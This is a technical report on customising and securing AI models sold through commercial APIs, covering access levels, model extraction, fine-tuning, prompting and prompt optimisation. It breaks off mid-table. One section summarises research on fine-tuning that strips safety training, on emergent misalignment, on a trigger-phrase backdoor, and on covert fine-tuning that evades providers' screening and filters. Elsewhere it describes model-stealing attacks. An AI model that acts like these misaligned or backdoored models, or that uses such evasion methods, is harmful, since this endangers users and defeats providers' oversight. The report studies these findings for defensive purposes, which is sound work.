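# Customising and securing AI models reached only through commercial APIs

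## What an AI API reveals and what it withholds

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A black-box API is a paid service that runs an AI model on the seller's computers and returns only the model's outputs. The customer's software sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and gets back a label, a score or some text. The seller keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour, and the values its internal layers compute while producing an answer. Many of the most capable models are sold only this way.

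A commercial AI API involves three parties. The provider runs the model, the developer pays for access and builds a product on it, and the end user uses that product, often without knowing whose model it contains. Developers usually want the model to do a somewhat different job from the one its makers intended, so they have to adapt it from outside. Other people want their own model that does the same work without paying the provider. Both groups have little to go on except the model's answers, so much of what they can do depends on how much information each answer contains.

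### From an image label to a list of word probabilities

Suppose a garden centre wants an app that names flowers from customers' photographs, and its developer buys image classification as a service. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page describes one such service, which returns a list of labels, each with a score between 0 and 1. The service can also check a picture for adult or violent content, but it reports the result only as a phrase on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", without a numeric score. Google says the coarse steps keep results stable when it upgrades the model.

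Inside a typical classifier, the last layer produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The provider can return every probability, the top few, or only the name of the winning class, which is called label-only access. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial providers usually hide the logits, because these make a model easier to copy, but return probabilities, because customers need to know when an answer is doubtful. Yet hiding the logits conceals little from a customer who receives all the probabilities at full precision. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the last term is the same for every class, so the customer lacks only one number per answer. Rounding the scores or dropping most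 of them conceals far more.

A text model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the service picks one. Some providers will return the logarithms of these probabilities on request. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, developers can request them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary that for GPT-4 had about 100,000. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives an example from Google's service, which has the same limit of 20. The developer asks the model to sort a lukewarm restaurant review into one of three classes. It answers "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, against −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A developer can accept answers above,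 say, 90% and send the rest to a person.

Not every service offers log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores the log-probability settings, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. Even where a service supports them, the field may come back empty, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions the fallback of asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is a poor substitute. A hundred repetitions estimate a probability near 50% only to within about five percentage points (one standard error), and in Dong's example the answer "Negative" would appear about once in 280 tries.

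### The levels of access

The table lists the forms of access that matter for the rest of this report. Embeddings, in the fifth row, are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an input internally, just before it produces an answer. Some providers sell them as a separate product.

| Access | What the garden centre's developer gets | What the developer can do with it | What an attacker can learn from it |
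|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Daisy" | Use the answer as it stands; measure error rates on labelled photographs | Where the model switches from one class to another, one query at a time; labels for training a copy |
| Top few scores | "Daisy 0.81, chamomile 0.09" | Set a confidence threshold; offer the end user alternatives | Which classes the model confuses, and how close an input lies to a switch |
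| Full scores | A probability for every class | Correct over-confident scores; relate the model's classes to new ones | Much richer training material for a copy; for simple models, the parameters themselves |
| Token log-probabilities | Scores for the likeliest next words | Flag doubtful passages; turn a text model into a classifier with thresholds | The same for text; on some past services, the width and weights of the last layer |
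| Embeddings | A few hundred or thousand numbers per photograph | Train a new final layer; search for similar pictures | Material for copying the part of the network that produces them |
| Provider-run fine-tuning | A private, further-trained version behind the same API | Change the weights without seeing them | How the model responds to training data of the attacker's choosing |
| Open weights | The model as a file | Any form of retraining or inspection | All the parameters, with no need for queries |

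The rows are only partly cumulative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what auditors of AI systems need, points out that anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and that log-probabilities are a stronger form of access than plain outputs. In the middle rows, one kind of access does not always include another. A provider may let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and still return only text from the result. An embeddings service may have no classifier attached. A developer choosing between services therefore has to check each item separately for the particular model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user's survey found that asking for several alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

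### Why ordinary transfer learning needs more than answers

If the garden centre had the model itself, its task would be routine. Suppose it sells 102 kinds of flower, and the classifier can recognise a thousand everyday objects but few of those species. The centre could use transfer learning, which means taking a trained network and training it further on new categories. This takes far less data than training from scratch, because edges and petal shapes look much the same whatever the labels.

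Such a network has two parts. The body turns a photograph x into a list of features g(x), and the final layer multiplies those features by a matrix W to get the logits. In the thorough form of transfer learning, the developer replaces W with a new matrix of 102 rows and retrains the whole network. For each batch of labelled photographs, the software computes the network's answers and measures their error. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This procedure requires the architecture, the current weights, the intermediate values of each layer and permission to overwrite the weights. A black-box API supplies none of these, so in provider-run fine-tuning the provider does the training on its own machines.

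The form of transfer learning that needs less computation freezes the body and trains only the new final layer. The developer runs each photograph through the network once, keeps the features, and fits the matrix to them. For ViT-B/16, a common image network with about 87 million parameters and 768 features, the new layer has 102 × 769 = 78,438 parameters, counting one constant per class, and an ordinary laptop can fit them in minutes. No gradient has to pass through the body, but the developer does need g(x), which a classification API discards after computing the scores. If a provider sells embeddings, the developer can do this kind of transfer learning without access to the weights.

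When an API returns only labels or scores, the developer has to change what goes into the model or what happens to its answers afterwards. One option is reprogramming, which reuses a model for a new task without changing its weights, by altering its inputs and reassigning the meaning of its output labels.

### How much one answer can carry

Information theory limits how much a single answer can reveal. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and carries less if some classes are more likely than others, as when a garden centre's customers mostly photograph roses. If the service returns the top five classes in order, with scores rounded to two decimals, the limit rises to about 83 bits, because there are about 2^50 possible ordered lists and each score adds at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. For a full list of 1,000 scores at 16 bits each, the limit is nearly 16,000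 bits, since the scores must add up to one and only 999 of them can vary freely.

The scores an API returns carry less information than their format could hold. Most of the thousand scores for a photograph of a rose, for example, will be close to zero. The model's structure limits the information further. If the last layer works from 768 features, all 1,000 logits depend on just those 768 numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this kind of dependence to recover the entire final matrix of two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries, after which OpenAI and Google changed their APIs.

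The gap between labels and scores shows up clearly in the number of queries an attacker needs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, worked through the case of logistic regression, a simple model that computes its score from d input numbers as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

This rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. Each query yields one equation, and d + 1 queries with random inputs are enough to solve for the whole model. When the service returns only the label, a query reveals only which side of the boundary the input falls on. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries for multiclass regression models and small neural networks. Withholding the scores did not prevent copying, though, because their label-only attacks still produced models that agreed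 with the original on more than 99% of the input space.

Extra information from an API helps an attacker only if someone has worked out how to use it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that try to fool image classifiers, found that the best methods using the top few scores did worse than the best methods using labels alone. An attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the labels, so the result must reflect a lack of research on attacks that use the top few scores, and it is not evidence that revealing those scores is safe.

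The extra information in scores helps the developer for the same reason it helps the attacker. Much adaptation from outside relies on zeroth-order optimisation, which improves an input or a small add-on by comparing the outputs at slightly different settings. If a small change to the photograph raises the score for the right flower from 0.81 to 0.83, the developer knows to go further in that direction. If the API returns only a label, the answer is "daisy" both times, and the developer learns almost nothing about whether the change helped.

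### Adapting a model and copying it

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is a standard and often authorised technique. It is used, for instance, to make a small, cheap model imitate a large one, and the OpenAI reference includes a setting that stores outputs for use in the company's distillation product. Model extraction is the use of queries to recover the parameters of a model under attack, called the target, or to train an unauthorised copy of it. One can judge the copy by how well it performs the task or by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the target's answers, including the wrong ones. For example, if the target mistakes every chamomile for a daisy, a copy with high fidelity does too.

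Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the second kind of extraction in three steps: write queries, record the target's answers, and train a new model to minimise the difference between its answers and the recorded ones. Legitimate customisation can use the same steps. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, propose that a customer send each training photograph to the paid API once and record the probabilities. The customer then trains a final layer on a free local network to match them, and does all further adaptation on the local model. On Flowers102, a standard set of flower photographs, this took roughly a thousand API calls and reached 86.6% accuracy, against 71.3% for the unadapted paid model. On a set of car photographs, however, the local model reached 43.2% and the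 paid one 65.2%. The paper acknowledges that its first stage is "mechanistically similar to knowledge distillation" but differs in purpose, since the matched layer only prepares for the customer's own task.

Whether a customer is adapting a model or a rival is copying it, the provider's logs show the same thousand photographs of flowers and thousand answers. Those answers are useful for either purpose, so any restriction on them affects customers as well as rivals. The provider has to decide how much usefulness to give up for how much protection.

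### Who can apply which protection

The provider holds most of the controls. It decides which of the table's rows to offer, and at what precision and price. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists further measures the provider can take, such as monitoring queries for suspicious patterns and slightly perturbing the outputs. Only the provider sees the traffic of all its customers, so only it can notice one attacker spreading queries over several accounts. It cannot easily see, however, who is behind a developer's account.

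The developer controls what its own product passes on. The garden centre's app may receive scores from the API but show only the flower's name, so an end user who tries to copy the classifier has label-only access and needs many more queries. The developer can also require a login, cap the number of photographs per person, and make its API calls from its own server, which keeps the account key out of the app. Anyone who extracted the key from an app would get the developer's full level of access, at the developer's expense. OpenAI's API also accepts a hashed identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI trace abuse to one person. None of these measures protects the underlying model from the provider's other customers, so a developer who has spent months customising a model still depends on the provider for part of its defence.

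End users have the least information and control. They can choose which photographs and personal details to submit and can keep their passwords safe, but they cannot see how many companies handle the data or what the model's answers reveal. From a developer's perspective, end users are also the group most likely to include an attacker, just as developers are from a provider's perspective.

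## Fine-tuning a model through its provider

Some providers will fine-tune a model for a customer. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets a private version of the model through the same API. In 2026 OpenAI began to withdraw this service, and the other large providers offer it mainly for smaller or older models.

### What the developer uploads

Suppose the garden centre now wants a chat assistant that answers plant-care questions in its own style. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies customers' questions together with the replies the centre would like to give. Training makes each token of those replies more probable, given the question x and the tokens before it, by minimising

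L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a fine-tuning job needs at least 10 examples to run, but 10 examples barely change the model. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good examples and building up to hundreds or thousands. It also warns that training on a large, uncurated set of company data can make the model worse. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

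Staff often find it easier to choose between two replies than to write a perfect one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such choices. For each question the developer supplies a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, and training minimises

L = −ln σ(β [ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model favours a over b more strongly than the original did. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

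In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions and a grader instead of written replies. The grader is a program or another model that scores answers. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) describes graders built from fixed rules, AI judges or the customer's own code. In April Microsoft (2026) added GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as graders. The method suits tasks with checkable answers, such as whether a recommended product is in the catalogue. A careless grader makes the model worse. If it gives points for any mention of drainage, the assistant will soon learn to mention drainage even in answers about opening hours.

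Providers often avoid retraining every weight. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the correction has rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Google lets users make a similar choice, which it calls "adapter size", and says larger adapters can learn more complex tasks but need more data and time.

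### What the developer gets back

The developer receives a name or address to call, some training statistics and usually several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Microsoft keeps the last three, and Google gives each checkpoint its own address. If the loss on held-out examples rises while the loss on the training examples keeps falling, the model has begun to memorise the training examples, and an earlier checkpoint may be better.

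Microsoft also reports the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. This figure can mislead because a single wrong word can make an answer harmful. For example, a plant may die if the model writes "Water it monthly" instead of "Water it weekly". The developer therefore needs a separate test of whether the answers are right.

The weights, the correction and the gradients stay with the provider, so the developer cannot inspect what else the tuning changed or move the tuned model to a competitor's service. Microsoft charges by the hour to host a tuned model, even when nobody uses it. It deletes a deployment after 15 idle days, although the customer can deploy the model again. Microsoft also advises using the same system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and in use, because the model may otherwise perform worse.

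Customers with confidential data should check where the training happens. Microsoft's standard tier keeps the data in a chosen region, while its cheaper global tier copies data and weights to wherever Microsoft has capacity.

### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page describes the end of the company's self-serve fine-tuning. The table also lists the base models' shutdown dates, because a tuned version stops working when its base model does.

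| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | No customer can create new jobs |
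| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI promised in May to keep serving existing tuned models until it retired their base models. On 14 October it gave the last four base models in the table three months' notice, although its own policy sets a minimum of six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. A customer who trains a model on 5 January can expect to use it for nine days before the 14 January shutdown. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that these customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown date.

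Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own retirement schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) said that tuned GPT-4o models would run until 31 March 2027. Tuned GPT-4.1 models were to run for a year after training on GPT-4.1 ended. In June Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, which would keep existing tuned versions running until October 2027. A developer with a tuned model should therefore check the host's dates as well as the model maker's.

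### What other providers will tune

Among the large cloud providers, Microsoft came closest to offering fine-tuning of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Its guide listed GPT-5, released in August 2025, for reinforcement fine-tuning in private preview, and Microsoft moved this to "gated" general availability at the end of May 2026. By December, OpenAI had released several stronger generations of models.

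Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), supported fine-tuning for more models in June 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and dates from March 2024. Bedrock also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

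The sample code in Google's July instructions uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is newer than most of Amazon's options. But Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. So developers can still have a closed model tuned, but not one of the strongest.

Services that train open-weight models give the customer far more control. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reduces training to four functions that generate tokens, compute gradients, update weights and save the state. The customer writes the program that calls them, including the loss or reward, and Tinker runs the hardware. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the available models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters and include Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and the company's own Inkling. In November Microsoft put a similar service, Programmed Training, into public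 preview (Brady, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab also says customers have trained models that beat frontier models at the customers' own tasks. The company sells the service, so its claim justifies running a trial rather than assuming the same result. In one comparison it published, supervised fine-tuning raised the tool-use accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, from 42.9% to 63.2%. A method in which the model also learns from its own responses raised it to 70.6%. The gains are large, but the starting accuracy was low, and the comparison does not show how a stronger model with a good prompt would have done.

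Open weights also protect the customer if a hosting company retires the base model. The customer can run the same model elsewhere and repeat the fine-tuning there, but only if they have kept the training data and code.

### Reasons for the withdrawal, and objections to it

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it saw fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, similarly argued in a LinkedIn post quoted by Sawers that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, said that a few firms with specialist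 teams are training more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead.

Some of OpenAI's customers were not persuaded. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompts and retrieved documents did not give them a consistent personality. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money already spent on a tuned model would be wasted, and pointed out that few models could be tuned anyway. Another suspected that OpenAI was short of computing power, and a commenter in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that it was cutting costs.

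OpenAI's reasons are plausible for tasks where fine-tuning mainly taught a model to follow a format. But falling use is weak evidence that customers no longer need the service. OpenAI did not open its newer models to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so customers had to choose between an old model they could train and a much better one they could only prompt. Many would have picked the better model even if they wanted to train it. The forum posts are anecdotes without side-by-side tests, so they do not show how many tasks still need training.

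### How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety

Before release, providers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the customer doesn't intend it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and ran Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They put 330 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade.

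Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost under $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The result with Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, is more worrying for an ordinary developer. Training on it raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

A later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), offers a partial explanation. It found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers changes those opening tokens, because none of the examples begins with a refusal. Both papers tested older models, so their percentages should not be applied to current ones.

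In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a different problem in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

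In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than the flawed code itself. The misaligned model still refused most directly harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed most of the problem. The team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase was present. That model seemed normal in general conversation unless the phrase appeared.

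*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of result from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. The tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In one model, a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause misalignment, so using a small adapter is no safeguard. The garden centre should therefore check old customer-service replies before training on them, particularly for dangerous advice about pesticides.

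Reinforcement fine-tuning also carries this risk. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers could make it broadly misaligned. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment in models they had tuned on bad data. They traced the misalignment to patterns inside the network, which API customers, unlike providers, cannot monitor.

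### Providers' screening and its limits

A provider can screen the uploaded data, test the tuned model before release and filter its answers afterwards. Microsoft, for example, runs safety evaluations before a customer can deploy a checkpoint from a paused fine-tuning job. These measures stop obvious abuse, such as a file full of weapon instructions.

Screening examples one at a time cannot catch harm that comes from their combined effect. Alpaca is mostly harmless material, so a filter has little to remove. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a determined attacker could also get past dataset inspection, safety evaluations and output filters together. The tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Stricter filters would catch more attacks but would also reject more legitimate data, such as a garden centre's examples about poisonous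 plants and sprays. Developers therefore still need to test a model after its fine-tuning job passes the provider's checks.

### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

The developer should first try the best available model with a carefully written prompt, a few examples and any documents it needs. Fine-tuning is worth considering if the model still fails on a fixed set of test questions and the problem is inconsistent behaviour, such as in its tone or classifications. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts that change, such as prices and stock levels.

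The financial case can be checked with a simple inequality:

n × s > h + C/m

Here n is the number of requests per month, s the saving per request, h the monthly hosting cost, C the one-off cost of data, training and testing, and m the number of months before the base model shuts down. The saving can include the cost of mistakes the tuned model avoids.

Shorter prompts were once a common source of savings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80% through fine-tuning. If the garden centre did the same, from 2,500 tokens to 500, it would save $0.002 per request at $1 per million tokens. If hosting cost $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, and the one-off work cost $6,000, the centre would need about 980,000 requests a month to break even over a year. If the provider were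 to retire the base model in six months, it would need 1.23 million a month. Few garden centres have that many customers, so the centre would need better answers to justify the expense.

### A safety check before and after training

The check compares the tuned model with its own base, so the developer has to prepare it before training starts.

1. Write the test questions and record the base model's answers, using the product's real system message and settings. Include harmful requests, legitimate requests that resemble them (such as which plants are toxic to dogs) and open questions unrelated to the product. The legitimate requests show whether the model has begun to refuse too much.
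2. Put the same questions to every checkpoint that might go live, several times each, because a misaligned model may answer normally most of the time. Repeat some of them without the system message, and some in the format of the training data, in case the bad behaviour depends on a cue.
3. Compare the rates, and have a person read a sample of the answers. No failures in 300 independent trials still leaves room for a true rate of about 1% (at 95% confidence). To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, the developer needs about 770 trials per model.
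4. If the tuned model is worse, try an earlier checkpoint, or remove suspect data and add examples of proper refusals, then repeat the whole check. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that adding safety examples reduced the damage but did not fully restore the original model's behaviour.

Microsoft's permissions help enforce this check. An ordinary user can train a model, but only someone with an owner role can deploy it, so a company can require the owner to see the results first. The company should leave automatic deployment off, because that setting puts a model into service as soon as training succeeds.

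## Adapting a model with prompts, examples and retrieved documents

A developer can also adapt a model by changing only the text sent to it. This works with any text model, including the newest ones that providers will not fine-tune, and the API only has to return answers. Because the model's weights don't change, the developer must include the added text in every request.

The easiest change to try is a better-written instruction. If that is not enough, the developer can add worked examples, then add documents retrieved for each question, and finally use a program to search for a better prompt. Before starting, the developer needs a set of test questions with known answers to tell whether each change helps.

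### Written instructions

An instruction works by changing the text the model uses to predict each next token. Suppose the garden centre wants to sort customers' emails into five groups, including plant care, orders and complaints. A useful first prompt lists the groups, specifies which to choose when an email fits two, and sets the exact format of the model's answer.

Longer instructions are not always better. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line prompt with a carefully hand-written longer one on two open-weight models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several paragraphs, the longer prompt lowered the score by 2.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised their scores by 2.0 and 4.0 points respectively, though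 the smaller gain could easily be chance. It therefore makes sense to start with a short prompt and add a rule only when errors in testing show that it is needed.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the AIME-2025 mathematics competition. Trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut it from 76% to 10%. With the trivia added, the model ended most replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A filled-in example of the required format would probably be safer than a placeholder.

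### Worked examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting solved examples into the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms "few-shot" for a prompt with a few examples and "zero-shot" for one with only instructions. The garden centre could include sixteen past emails, each followed by the right group.

Examples are good at conveying an output format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that this was mainly what worked solutions did for capable models on mathematics problems, and that they did not improve the reasoning. Examples can help more when the task is hard to describe. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested closed models on a puzzle about positions in a network of fruit names, with little or no reasoning allowed. The models improved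 substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples.

Whether examples in the prompt help depends on the model. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about materials science images from 52% to 74%, but examples made Qwen2.5-VL-32B notably worse.

Unrepresentative examples can also mislead a model. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a test where all sixteen examples followed one sentence pattern, while other patterns in the test reversed its spatial logic. Accuracy fell from an already very low 7.35% to 3.75%. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, the model scored 0.21%, because it had learned from the examples to always name a direction. The garden centre should therefore include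 some emails that fit none of its groups among its examples.

Sixteen example emails of 150 tokens each add 2,400 tokens to every request. At $1 per million tokens, that adds $240 to the cost of processing 100,000 emails.

### Retrieving documents for each question

A fixed prompt is a poor place for thousands of product pages or for prices that change weekly. Retrieval fetches the relevant text for each question instead. The developer splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding q and compares it with each passage's embedding d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

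cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, along with an instruction to answer from them and to indicate when they do not contain the answer. The centre can update a price by editing one passage. Ordinary keyword search can replace the embeddings or run alongside them, and often works better for product codes and Latin names.

When an answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage or the model may have misused it. To tell which, the developer should record whether the right passage was fetched for each test question. If it was not, rewording the instructions for the answer will not help. Passages from outside the company may also contain hostile instructions, which the developer has to guard against separately.

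Retrieved documents improved GPT-4o's programs for a specialised AMD chip in a test by Agrawal and colleagues. On average, the programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector hardware when the model had no help and 16.33% when it was given passages from technical manuals. With a prompt written by the researchers' optimiser, the average reached 26.85% without retrieval during programming. However, the optimiser had received manual passages matched to compiler errors while writing the prompt, so it could include the manuals' advice. Building information into the prompt this way suits the fixed rules of a chip but would not suit the centre's stock list.

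### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Automatic prompt optimisation hands the rewriting to a program. The developer supplies labelled cases, a scoring rule and a budget of trial runs, also called rollouts. One trial run puts one case through the system and scores the result. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop:

1. Split the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets, and write a starting prompt.
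2. Run the prompt on the training cases and collect the failures.
3. Give the prompt and the failures to a language model, here called the proposer, and ask for revised prompts.
4. Score each revision on the validation cases.
5. Keep the best and return to step 2 until the budget runs out. Some methods also combine good prompts.
6. Score the final prompt on the test cases.

The loop needs only text from the API. The main methods differ in what they propose and in the information behind each proposal.

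*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the proposer a list of earlier prompts with their scores, plus a few sample problems. In an example from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), the scores range from 37 for "The solution to this involves" to 72 for "Let's solve the problem". The proposer has to infer a better phrase from the pattern, with no explanation of what went wrong. *Revisiting OPRO* also found that small models make poor proposers.

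*DSPy* (2023) introduced a library in which the developer defines a task's inputs and outputs and an optimiser fills in the prompts. Its simplest optimisers add examples without changing the instruction. They run the program on training cases and insert the runs that pass the scoring rule into the prompt as demonstrations. MIPRO, from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), also has a model write candidate instructions based on the data and the program's structure. It then fits a statistical model to scores from small batches to predict which pairings of instruction and demonstrations are worth testing next. Another DSPy optimiser, SIMBA, runs the same cases several times, compares the successes with the failures, and adds either a rule or a successful run to the prompt (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez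 and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*).

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) gives the proposer much more information. The proposer receives the current prompt and, for a handful of cases, the model's reasoning and tool calls, the score, and written feedback such as a compiler error. It uses these to diagnose the failures and rewrite the instruction. GEPA then tests the new prompt on the same cases and runs the full validation set only if the score improves.

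GEPA also keeps every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one validation case, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every case. A prompt that handles complaints unusually well can therefore be kept even if its average score is mediocre. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those it keeps, favouring those that lead on more cases. In Agrawal and colleagues' test on four tasks, this selection rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the current best prompt.

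One of Giummarra and colleagues' runs on MATH-500 shows the process on a small scale. The one-line starting prompt scored 85.9 in validation, on a measure combining accuracy and format. The first revision told the model to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 86.8. A second revision, built on the first, added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about particular topics, and scored 91.9. GEPA discarded two further proposals after testing them on only a few cases.

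### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement fine-tuning that favours answers scoring above the average for the same question. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task.

| Task | Original score | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step search) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
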